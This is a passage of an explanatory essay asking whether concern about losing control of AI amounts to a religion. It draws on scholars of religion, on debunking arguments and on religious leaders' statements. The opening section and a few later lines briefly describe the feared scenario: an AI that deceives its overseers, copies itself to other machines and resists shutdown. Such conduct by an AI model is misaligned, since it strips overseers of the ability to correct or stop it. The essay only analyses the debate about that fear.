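# Is concern about losing control of AI a religion? The comparison, the psychology behind it and the case against it

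## What the comparison with religion claims, and how to test it

AI control concern is the belief that people could lose the ability to direct or stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with catastrophic results. Those who hold it fear that an AI system could acquire aims its makers never intended, deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself to other machines and resist shutdown. They worry most about a loop in which AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow. The researchers, funders, campaigners and writers who work to prevent this outcome make up the AI safety community. Some work at universities and charities, others at the companies building the technology, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of their arguments began in the rationalist community, a movement around the website LessWrong and related blogs whose members try to reason better using probability theory and psychology.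 Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, is a major funder. Concern has recently spread well beyond these groups. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, although he writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he did not know how worried he ought to be.

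People often state their estimate of the danger as a single number, nicknamed p(doom) for "probability of doom", and these estimates differ enormously. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two months later the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" to the broader possibility that within a year misaligned AI would end normal life for his readers, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg (2026) quotes both men in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the sceptic Yann LeCun, who thinks doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures cover different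 events over different periods, so nobody can sensibly average them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". The economist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), describes the practice as making up a number to avoid thinking through the complications.

Critics compare people who worry about losing control of AI to members of a religion or doomsday cult, or to followers of an ideology. Scholars of religion have also drawn parallels with apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it.

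### Three claims in one word

The comparison with religion combines three claims that need quite different evidence. The descriptive claim is that the AI safety community resembles a religion in its beliefs, practices or social life. The explanatory claim is that its members believe what they do because of control anxiety (distress at not being able to direct events), not because of the arguments they give. The dismissive claim is that everyone else can therefore set those beliefs aside.

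Suppose that some residents of a valley think the dam above them is about to fail. They meet every Sunday, revere the retired surveyor who first raised the alarm, and no longer speak to neighbours who disagree. The descriptive claim is true of them. If they all joined after reading an inspection report about cracks in the concrete, the explanatory claim is false. If instead none of them ever saw the report, and a flood that terrified them as children fully accounts for their belief, the explanatory claim is true. The dismissive claim can still be false in that case, because the dam's condition doesn't depend on why they believe it will fail, and someone should still read the report to assess the danger.

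Wennerberg makes the comparison with religion without using it to dismiss the concern. His essay refers to "prophets of doom" and an "omniscient machine God", and offers a psychological theory that the prophets take an unacknowledged pleasure in imagining the apocalypse, but he declines to judge whether their predictions are true. Others use the word "religion" less carefully. A participant in *Is rationalism a religion*, a discussion on LessWrong, observed that people call a movement a religion to imply that its followers are dogmatic without having to say so, and that "cult" is the stronger version of the same move. Such an accusation is hard to answer because it is implied rather than stated.

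### Religion, cult and ideology

Scholars define religion in three main ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* shows that these can give very different results. One way is by content, meaning what people believe in. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". Later scholars broadened the definition to include traditions without gods, so that belief in the Dao or the law of karma also counts. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack coined the word "superempirical" for the objects of such beliefs, which are neither empirical things nor produced by them. Concern about losing control of AI meets neither Tylor's test nor Schilbrack's, because engineers would have built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, out of chips and electricity, even if it had powers that people once attributed to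 gods.

Functional definitions identify a religion by what it does for people. For the sociologist Émile Durkheim, a religion is any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. For the theologian Paul Tillich, it is whatever dominant concern organises a person's values. Neither definition requires a god, and scholars who follow them have counted Marxism, nationalism, capitalism and even celebrity fandom as religions. A rationalist whose friends, housemates and career all revolve around AI risk could well have a religion in both senses. Gowers, whose "anxiety of choice" was climate change until recently, plainly does not have that religion. The same belief can therefore be religious for one person and not for another. And if religion is whatever holds a group together, every cohesive group has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such universality "not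 a discovery but a product of one's definition".

The family-resemblance approach comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that the things we call games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities. One version for religion lists five features:

- belief in superempirical beings or powers
- ethical norms
- worship rituals
- participation that members believe brings them benefits
- members who see themselves as a distinct community

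A way of life with four or five of these features is a clear case of religion, and one with three is a borderline case. One with two is not a religion, though it may be a "quasi-religion" worth comparing with religion. The AI safety community has ethical norms, and its rationalist wing sees itself as distinct. The community has no superempirical beings and little that resembles worship. The classification therefore depends on the benefits. Human survival would be a large benefit, but sceptics would enjoy it too, so a strict reader counts two features and a generous reader counts three. Some scholars require superempirical belief so as to exclude nationalism and capitalism, and this requirement also excludes concern about AI control.

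The usefulness of each definition depends on the purpose, and no single one is correct. But a critic who uses the word "religion" should define it, because readers who have Tylor's definition in mind will take a remark about tight-knit social life as an accusation of believing in spirits.

The word "cult" is even more troublesome. It has a neutral sense, "collective veneration or worship", which Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* quotes from a 1999 encyclopedia of world religions. According to the same encyclopedia, Westerners usually use the word for a group that has strayed from normal religion, often a new one that they find foreign, peculiar or dangerous. Since the 1970s scholars have tended to write "new religious movement" instead. The sociologist Eileen Barker does so partly out of politeness and partly for a logical reason. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014), she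 argues that anyone who wants to find out whether a movement abuses children or commits murder has to define the movement without reference to those things. If abuse is part of what "cult" means, calling a movement a cult assumes the answer before anyone investigates. Inform, a British charity that gathers information on minority religions, applies the same principle in *When is a Group a Cult?* It does not deny that religions can do harm, but it prefers to report particular facts, for instance that a movement's founder has a murder conviction.

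Barker lists some traits to look for in a new movement, but warns that there are many exceptions. Its members are mostly converts, who are keener than people born into a faith. They are not typical of the wider society; in the 1970s they were disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle class. Many such movements have a charismatic founder with authority over large parts of the followers' lives, and draw a sharp distinction between "them" and "us". Outsiders are often suspicious of them. Barker also asks researchers to distinguish between the movement, its leaders and its ordinary members, which matters a good deal when the evidence concerns one of the small cult-like groups that have formed around the rationalist community.

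Roberts (2025), in *Ideology*, doubts that the uses of the word "ideology" have any unity. Some writers mean a comprehensive worldview, others a partisan doctrine, and others false beliefs that help prop up illegitimate power. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, separate pejorative conceptions from nonpejorative ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conservative opponents of the Enlightenment used the word as a term of abuse for deliberate schemes to reform traditions and beliefs, and warned against the rationalism behind them. Moller (2024) proposes a neutral definition with three ingredients: a basic moral claim, a worldview that rests on it, and an attempt to carry that worldview into social institutions. Much AI safety campaigning fits this definition fairly well. It starts from the claim that human extinction would be a moral catastrophe, treats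 AI as a decisive danger, and asks governments to act accordingly. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and see delay as the main danger. They fit the definition equally well, and calling either side an ideology in this sense leaves open whether it is right.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Judging a belief false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to his views on alienation, anyone who wants to reject those views must still find a flaw in the reasons he gave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, makes a similar point in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist August Kekulé first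 saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but Yudkowsky writes that so many experiments now support the structure that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky has a stake in the subject, but philosophers who have none agree with him on this point.

They also agree on an exception, which the explanatory claim about AI needs. A belief's origins matter when the process that produced it would have done so whether or not the belief was true. Kahane calls such processes "off track". Examples are settling a question by tossing a coin and the devotion of a mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite. The argument against such a belief is that an off-track process explains why the person holds it, so the person is not justified in holding it. In a classic example, Freud traced belief in God to inherited guilt over a crime against a primal father. Few scientists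 now take his theory seriously, but *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) accepts that it would undermine religious belief if it were true, since people would feel the guilt whether or not God existed.

The premise about causes is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some off-track influence in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no evidence against relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process leave no room for a truth-tracking one. The debunking fails if anxiety only drew a person's attention to AI and they were then persuaded by arguments. It also fails if anxiety created the belief but good reasons, found later, now sustain it.

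Even a successful debunking does not show that the belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. A critic who wanted to infer falsehood from origins would have to find a process that yields error more often than truth, and such processes are rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let T be the claim that AI will escape human control, and B the fact that a certain group believes it. Then

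odds of T given B = prior odds of T × P(B if T is true) / P(B if T is false).

If the group would believe T either way, the two probabilities on the right are equal, so their ratio is one and the odds don't change. The group's belief is then not evidence for or against the danger.

How much this matters depends on why someone is worried. Someone who has worked through the technical arguments doesn't need the group's belief as evidence. Someone who worries only because Hubinger said 10% is relying on his judgement, and has good reason to ask what shaped it. Kahane notes that a belief's origins matter most when people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. If Hinton is right that these probabilities are gut feelings, then a p(doom) estimate given without an argument is highly vulnerable to debunking, much more so than a worked argument about how a machine might evade its overseers.

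### Five questions for judging fairness

The following questions help to tell a fair comparison from a merely dismissive one.

1. Are the shared features distinctive, or common to most movements? Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, found in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015) that he could map medicine on to religion with no trouble (white-robed priests, an annual ritual, heretics), and then did the same for the habit of not stepping in front of buses. Leaders, books and regular meetings therefore prove very little. He also thought that this rebuttal goes slightly too far. Environmentalism can supply a person's friends, art and whole philosophy of life in a way that gun control cannot, even if "community" or "culture" describes the result better than "religion" does. Features of that rarer kind are the ones a critic needs to find.

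2. Does evidence support the claimed cause? Kahane complains that writers often slide from a surprising hypothesis about the source of a view to treating the hypothesis as established. In the case of AI the hypotheses do not even agree. Many people took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, Axios reported, which would make the alarm a calculation. Wennerberg believes the alarm is sincere and detects a thrill in it. On the control-anxiety account it is a symptom of distress. Psychologists have run experiments on whether a lost sense of control changes what people believe, but a general tendency would still leave open what persuaded any particular researcher.

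3. Do believers revise their views? Revision alone is a poor sign of open-mindedness, because failed prophets revise too. Barker recalls that William Miller recalculated his date for the end of the world in 1844, and that other groups have decided the promised event did take place, only in the spirit world. It counts for more when believers say in advance what would change their minds, move in both directions, and sometimes give the belief up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes updates to its expected dates for superhuman AI, and a new date by itself does not show which sort of revision has taken place.

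4. Does the same test condemn the opposing side? Debunking explanations may be available for a belief and for its denial, as Kahane observes, and he counts self-interest among the commonest off-track influences. People with careers or savings in AI have a motive to expect that it will go well. Accelerationists, too, look forward to a transformed world. A test that discredits both parties leaves their dispute where it was.

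5. Does anything follow about the danger itself? From resemblance to a religion, nothing does. If a community punishes dissent, outsiders should give its forecasts less weight, but the risk is no smaller for that. Evidence about the risk has to come from the technology. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios relates, found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning better methods of giving AI the aims its makers intend. Engineers can look for evidence on both points without knowing anything about the temperament of the people who raised them.

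## Scholars of religion on AI and the apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gives the most detailed version of the descriptive claim. He compared popular books about robots with ancient writings about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci found all three in popular writing on robotics and AI. In 2010 he published a book and also an article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, which sets out much of his textual evidence.

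### The machine heaven of Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci's ancient sources include the Book of Revelation and Paul's letters, along with Jewish works such as 1 Enoch and 2 Baruch. Their writers expected God to defeat the forces that make good people suffer, and to do it soon. God would then found a new kingdom free of evil. Sinful human beings could not live there as they were, so they would receive glorified, angelic bodies. The modern sources are mainly four books, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec (*Mind Children*, 1988, and *Robot*, 1999) and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999, and *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005). Almost none of the writers Geraci studies believe in the biblical God. He is comparing the shape of their beliefs with the shape of the old ones, and he finds these parallels:

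- Apocalyptic writers divide the world into good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body, and they value the mind.
- The division makes them unhappy with life as it is. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death.
- Rescue is near and certain. In place of God's plan they put evolution, which leads to the singularity, a point at which AI improves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Kurzweil derives it from a "Law of Accelerating Returns", and another author, Hugo de Garis, suggests that the laws of physics may require it.
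- A new world follows. Moravec imagines robots spreading through the universe and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought".
- People get new bodies by uploading, which means copying a mind into a machine. Even the machine is optional in the end, since Kurzweil thinks that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".
- The dead rise. Both men hold that a person is a pattern, so a sufficiently exact simulation of someone who has died would be as good as the original.

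Some of these parallels are weak. Many people resent death without belonging to an apocalyptic movement, and a forecast of rapid change is not in itself religious. The resurrection of the dead is a stronger parallel, because no trend in computing implied it and few secular programmes of any kind promise it. Geraci also admits some variety among the writers he discusses. Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Moravec warned in *Mind Children* that "superintelligence is not perfection", which fits poorly with reading him as a prophet of heaven.

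Geraci also calls these beliefs "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs" and offers Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religious tradition, trees, rivers and manufactured things can all have *kami*, a kind of sacred power. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. On Geraci's account, people in such a culture welcome robots into ordinary life and have less need for a story in which machines rescue people from their bodies.

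The contrast is good evidence that religion affects how a public receives robots. It is much weaker evidence about why Moravec and Kurzweil made their predictions, because they also had a non-religious reason, which was that computing power had grown exponentially for decades. Under Kahane's condition, a suspect cause debunks a belief only if it rules out a sound one, and religious influence does not do that here. Christian habits of thought could explain why Kurzweil wanted to raise the dead, and hardware trends could explain why he expected powerful machines.

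Geraci doesn't treat the parallel as a refutation. In the 2010 article he wants people to debate these "cryptotheologies" openly because they influence public funding and policy, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He doubts the predictions for other reasons. In *Engineering prophecies* he remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses, and that the leap from better email software to godlike machines is larger than its proponents admit. The first remark takes the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims, and it works only if forecasts about computers belong in the same class as prophetic books such as 2 Baruch. The second is an engineering argument, which people can recheck as software improves.

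More recently, Geraci has added two explanations, in an Associated Press story that Value The Markets' *AI Apocalypse* reprinted. Twenty years ago the fantasy made little money, he said, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close. He also believes that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", and that AI may attract people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion. But if everyone is inherently religious, so are the people who think AI is overrated, and the trait cannot explain why others disagree with them.

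### Does the parallel extend to warnings?

Nearly all of Geraci's material consists of promises. Moravec expected humanity to enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, and later to live for ever in cyberspace. He worried little about dangerous machines because he thought "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. People who worry about losing control of AI disagree, because they think a company could build a system whose aims nobody understands, sell it at a profit and then find that it cannot switch the system off.

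A person who fears extinction from AI need not feel alienated from the body and wants the present world to continue, so none of the three elements in Geraci's 2008 article need apply. Such people do share Kurzweil's expectation that machines will overtake human intelligence, perhaps very quickly. Some also share his hope for a heaven-like future, such as a researcher who fears extinction this decade but hopes that a well-behaved superintelligence would let people live for thousands of years.

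Geraci's treatment of science fiction shows how broadly the category of Apocalyptic AI can be applied. Charles Stross wrote about selfish, domineering machines that use uploaded human minds as currency, and Cory Doctorow wrote a murder mystery centred on uploading. Geraci recognises that neither writer promotes the singularity, yet he concludes that they help to spread Apocalyptic AI by making its promises familiar. But if promises and warnings both count as spreading the same faith, it is hard to see what anyone could write about powerful AI that would not count.

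Others have applied the comparison directly to fear. *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), likens dread of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival in Jewish thought brings on a final crisis and then messianic redemption. The analogy does not fit people who expect the crisis but no golden age afterwards. Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing at the Open University, criticises Geraci for considering only religion and overlooking race. He connects Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparable, irreversible disaster) with a "White Crisis", and argues that together they help to maintain white dominance when others challenge it, though perhaps only as rhetoric. Establishing this would require evidence about the people who hold these beliefs and what they gain from them,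 which reading their books cannot provide.

### Singler on how people tell the story

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied living people, whereas Geraci's 2010 article mostly studies texts. Singler (2026) describes her methods as traditional and digital ethnography, meaning she observes and talks to people in person and online. Her subjects include digital religions, public discussion of AI, and transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of human life and ability through technology. She has done fieldwork in Britain, the United States and Japan, and on social media. Ethnography is well suited to studying what people say to one another and what a story means to them. It is less suited to establishing why they came to believe the story, and it cannot predict how a future machine will behave.

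Singler treats AI as something people understand largely through stories. In their introduction to a Cambridge collection on religion and AI, she and Watts write that AI, like religion, remains "enmeshed in our imaginaries, narratives, institutions and aspirations". Part of her research concerns the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war on a date known as Judgement Day. She points out that people have always used prophecies of doom to criticise present behaviour as well as to predict the future, and a story about murderous machines can be a warning about the people who make them.

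Singler has also argued that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. She was already making this argument in 2018, at a conference in Bedford, England, held on land that a small millenarian group had once believed to be the site of the Garden of Eden. Her version of the explanatory claim is more even-handed than most because it applies equally to people who long for the singularity and people who dread it. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* she writes that she has spent much time considering where she herself falls between existential hope and existential despair.

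The story people tell about a risk affects what they do about it, even if the risk is real. For example, the introduction to an SSRC forum on religion and AI argues that the image of a coming "robot God" dominates discussion of AI's risks and distracts from the growing power of corporations. That may be so, but a government can worry about both, and a company that loses control of a powerful system has presumably already been allowed too much power.

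### Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, gives the fullest reply to the comparison and concedes more to it than the people it is aimed at usually do. He has some stake in the matter as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* appeared in the magazine *Noema* in February 2024, after upheavals at OpenAI led commentators to call the quarrel between accelerationists and safety advocates a "religious schism".

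Moynihan's central distinction is between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse completes a moral order. Evil loses, the good get what they were promised, and history turns out to have had a point. Extinction ends moral order altogether, because the creatures who cared about right and wrong disappear and the physical universe has no tendency to bring their values back. As he puts it, "extinction heralds only the ending of sense". If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be judged or vindicated, and nobody would be left to draw a lesson from it.

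Moynihan developed this distinction in a 2020 history of the idea of human extinction. He argued that the idea is modern and that earlier commentators had missed its novelty by stressing its continuity with religion. The idea did not fit well with the older view of the universe. Believers who thought that God had made the best possible world assumed that the cosmos was already full of life, so the death of one species would be sad, but mind and value would continue elsewhere. Astronomers have found no sign of other minds, so a modern person can believe that if human beings die out, everything that matters may go with them.

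Moynihan makes extensive concessions. He finds in Christian thought a long association between perfection and death, which he traces partly to an accident of language, since the Greek word for "perfect" is related both to *telos*, "end", and to a word meaning "to die". Christians disagreed about how eagerly to approach a perfection that would mean their death. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". But the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the spiritual accelerationists of their day.

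Safety advocates' ideas also resemble some medieval theology. Islamic theologians of the Ashʿarite school, and later Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected to the idea that God had to act within a rational order, and imagined a being with unlimited power. They therefore had to distinguish God's "ordered" power, the ways God has chosen to act, from God's "absolute" power, everything God could do. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He sees other religious echoes in the ambition to fill the universe with consciousness and in the hope that an aligned AI would settle all human disagreements, which recalls the thousand years of happiness on earth that some Christians expected.

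Moynihan favours the explanation that such ideas were inherited from theology, which seems plausible for the hope of a final, perfect answer to history. The parallel with Ockham could equally come from the problem itself, because anyone who thinks for long about an agent that nobody can overpower will wonder what keeps it good, whether or not they have read any theology.

Moynihan argues that even an inherited idea is not discredited by its origin, drawing on a dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of the Christian hope for the end of history. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress grew out of people's accumulating discoveries rather than Christian hope, as the world repeatedly failed to end and people gradually came to see history as their own work. He thought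 the idea was sound, but that people mistakenly stretched it to answer very large questions Christianity had left behind, such as what history is for.

Moynihan thinks the same thing may be happening to existential risk. He believes the risks from AI are real, but that people who work on them are tempted to make the subject meet needs that religion created and failed to satisfy. He says he may have done this himself in the conclusion of his book. He advises aiming for a world that is "survivable rather than solved" and being suspicious of anyone who wants to fix human values permanently in a machine. This advice is more useful than a general charge of religiosity because it helps readers identify which beliefs to distrust. It gives no reason to doubt the claim that an AI might resist shutdown, but it does give reason to examine more closely the claim that everything in the history of the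 universe depends on the next few years and that dissent is therefore a luxury.

### Feature by feature

The table compares four sets of beliefs on six points. The entries for AI control concern describe its usual form, and individuals differ.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | AI control concern | Nuclear war and climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | God | Evolution, through technology | Partial match: an immensely powerful AI, which people built | People, with weapons and fossil fuels |
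| Moral judgement | God defeats evil and vindicates the good | Mind triumphs over body | No match: people suffer whatever they deserve | None |
| Chosen survivors | The righteous | People who upload | No match: in an extinction, nobody | Nobody chosen, though wealth and location help |
| Certainty | God has settled the outcome | Progress makes it inevitable | Mostly no match: a probability that depends on what companies build | Depends on what governments do |
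| Date | Soon | Soon | Match: often years or decades | War could come at any time; warming is gradual |
| What people can do | Repent and keep faith | Help it along | No match: prevent it | Prevent or limit it |

AI forecasts most resemble apocalyptic prophecy when they set dates. Apocalyptic movements have most often failed on their dates, so critics are right to watch what forecasters do when a date passes. The agent is a partial match. A superintelligence that nobody could resist would have something like the power of Ockham's God, but in the usual scenario it doesn't care whether people are virtuous. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it, is a rare exception. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is close to the certainty of prophecy, but most of the other estimates leave a good chance of survival, and Christiano's forecast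 is conditional.

The last row matters most. In the apocalypses Geraci describes, the end is part of God's plan, and believers can only make sure they are on the right side of it. Someone who campaigns for a treaty on AI assumes that the end can be prevented. The Bible also has a warning of this kind in the Book of Jonah, where the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people mend their ways, and God spares the city. If AI control concern has a biblical model, Jonah is a better one than Revelation. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because a disaster that never comes could mean either that the warning worked or that it was a false alarm.

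The answers in the table are almost the same for fear of nuclear war and fear of climate change as for control concern. People, including scientists, have described both dangers in apocalyptic language. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe, but this imagery doesn't make the warheads any less real. Moynihan notes that enemies of the climate movement call its scientists fanatics, much as critics of AI safety do. Anyone who thinks the table makes control concern a religion should say the same about concern over nuclear weapons, and few would. The important difference, which the table doesn't cover, is that people have seen what an atomic bomb does to a city and have long records of rising temperatures, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. That is a real weakness in the case for alarm about AI, whatever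 safety researchers' religious beliefs or social ties.

### The debate between Singler and Croft

Singler put her view to Steven Croft, the former bishop of Oxford, in September 2026. They were the main speakers in an online discussion held by the Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that briefs journalists on religion. The event's page, Bowring's *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future* (2026), mentions warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade "through viruses or collapsing infrastructure". The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) gives a fuller account of what the two speakers said.

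Singler compared the singularity with the Rapture, an event in some American Protestant teaching in which God lifts the chosen to heaven. Uploading offers a similar escape from the physical world, with a superintelligence in God's place. She added that stories of AI doom also imagine a new order after the destruction. She mentioned Peter Thiel, the investor who has lectured on the Antichrist, in connection with people who treat any attempt to regulate AI or limit its environmental damage as an obstacle to progress. She thinks people should ask whether AI will destroy humanity, but also why they keep describing its future as either salvation or annihilation.

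Her point about the new order is open to Moynihan's objection. It describes accelerationists well, and perhaps safety researchers who expect paradise if all goes well, but people who fear that AI will kill everyone are not looking forward to what comes next. The headline in the organiser's news bulletin, Peacock's *Religion news 25 September 2026*, mentioned only resistance to AI acceleration, which it described as "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse", although Singler finds the same ideas among accelerationists.

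Croft accepted that religious language has entered the discussion but thought this was no excuse for ignoring the danger. Croft, who had spent almost 13 years in the House of Lords, said that political leaders had failed to take warnings about AI seriously over the past decade. Changes of government and prime minister made it hard to hold Parliament's attention. AI was entering warfare, healthcare and education faster than the public could discuss it, and the companies themselves kept having to revise their forecasts.

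Most of Croft's examples concern harms that are already happening, so they don't show that AI could cause extinction. Christian Today's *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop* reports that his farewell speech to the Lords in July also dwelt on mental health, misinformation, work and the concentration of power. But he could answer the argument from language without proving the worst case. He and Singler can both be right, since she was discussing how people describe the danger and he was discussing whether they act on it.

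### What religious leaders have said

On the whole, clergy have been more interested in who owns AI than in apocalyptic fears of losing control of it. If those fears were mainly Christian apocalypse in disguise, one might expect clergy to embrace them in those terms. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical (a formal papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*. *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Hedges, 2026) explains that the encyclical brings AI and religion together around ethics and human dignity. A passage quoted in Westminster Abbey's *Sermon preached at Evensong on Trinity Sunday 2026* describes technology as not inherently evil but "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. The Pope's biblical image is a choice between two human building projects, the tower of Babel and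 the walls of Jerusalem, rather than the end of the world. He has also warned of "oligopolistic control" of AI, in remarks reproduced by TORCH, Oxford University's humanities centre.

The encyclical drew fresh attention in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction. Religion Media Centre's *Religion news 9 September 2026* covered the Vatican's earlier warnings alongside the new ones and reported more urgent demands for international regulation. Christian Today's *Archbishop of Canterbury highlights benefits and risks of AI* reported that Archbishop Sarah Mullally of the Church of England joined the Pope in raising concerns about AI in June 2026, while also describing its benefits.

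Two biblical scholars give the apocalypse even less weight. According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright urged Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to AI and called speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern. James McGrath, who blogs as religionprof, fears idolatry more than a rebellion by AI. He writes in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) that his big concern is that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine".

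This suggests that religious tradition offers several ways of thinking about AI, and that the apocalyptic one is not the obvious choice for the people who know the tradition best. It doesn't disprove Geraci's account of where the ideas came from, because established churches have long been wary of people who announce the end of the world, and an idea can spread well beyond the institution that produced it.

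### "Religious" as a synonym for "irrational"

The clergy have another reason to dislike the comparison. A critic who uses "religion" as an accusation assumes that religious people believe things without good reason. Moynihan notes that "secular religion" is often used as this kind of insult. SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) describes a growing community of AI critics who are suspicious of the "religion-like quality" of the industry's grand announcements. A solemn tone is a poor guide to whether an announcement is true, though the critics' suspicion may be well founded.

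Singler objects to the premise on other grounds. In an interview with Louis Brickell, *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she says that much discussion treats prayer, icons and ritual as "irrational vestiges of earlier stages of civilisation", even while people in AI borrow religious language. She connects this with a flattering story that Westerners tell about their own rationality. In her view, noticing religious themes in talk about AI is a starting point for asking what people want and fear, and using those themes as a put-down cuts that inquiry short.

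Religious thinkers have long argued about superhuman power, and some of their arguments apply to AI. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it. Kaebnick applies the question to superintelligence in *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It*. If goodness does not depend on what the AI chooses, the AI may choose badly, and the best practical response might be "to run for the hills". If goodness is whatever the AI chooses, there is nothing to fear and people may as well prepare for the rapture. Kaebnick reads the Pope's encyclical as a warning against this second attitude, which he calls blind acceptance, and he recommends regulation and understanding instead.

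## The 2016 talk that called AI risk a religion

Geraci compared AI enthusiasts' promises with religion but did not treat the likeness as a refutation. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, went further on 29 October 2016, when he told Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for programmers, that belief in superintelligence is "a form of religion". He published the text as Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). According to a synopsis that Boucher quotes, apocalyptic ideas are a "cognitive hazard" to which clever people are especially prone, and Cegłowski hoped to vaccinate young developers against them.

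In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded and by then studied the risks of advanced AI, published a rebuttal. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* addresses all 22 of his points. A copy of the page has the byline Matthew Gray (2017), but MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) gives the author's name as Matthew Graves, a writer who had just joined the staff.

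### The objections to the argument itself

Cegłowski's target was a 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cegłowski breaks its argument into six premises: thinking minds exist, so they are possible; the brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy it; human intelligence is not the upper limit; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and whatever such a mind wanted, it would want to improve itself. If all six are true, an AI that reaches human level could redesign itself repeatedly and soon leave people far behind. Its aims need not resemble human ones, so it might destroy humanity in pursuit of something trivial. The usual example is a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

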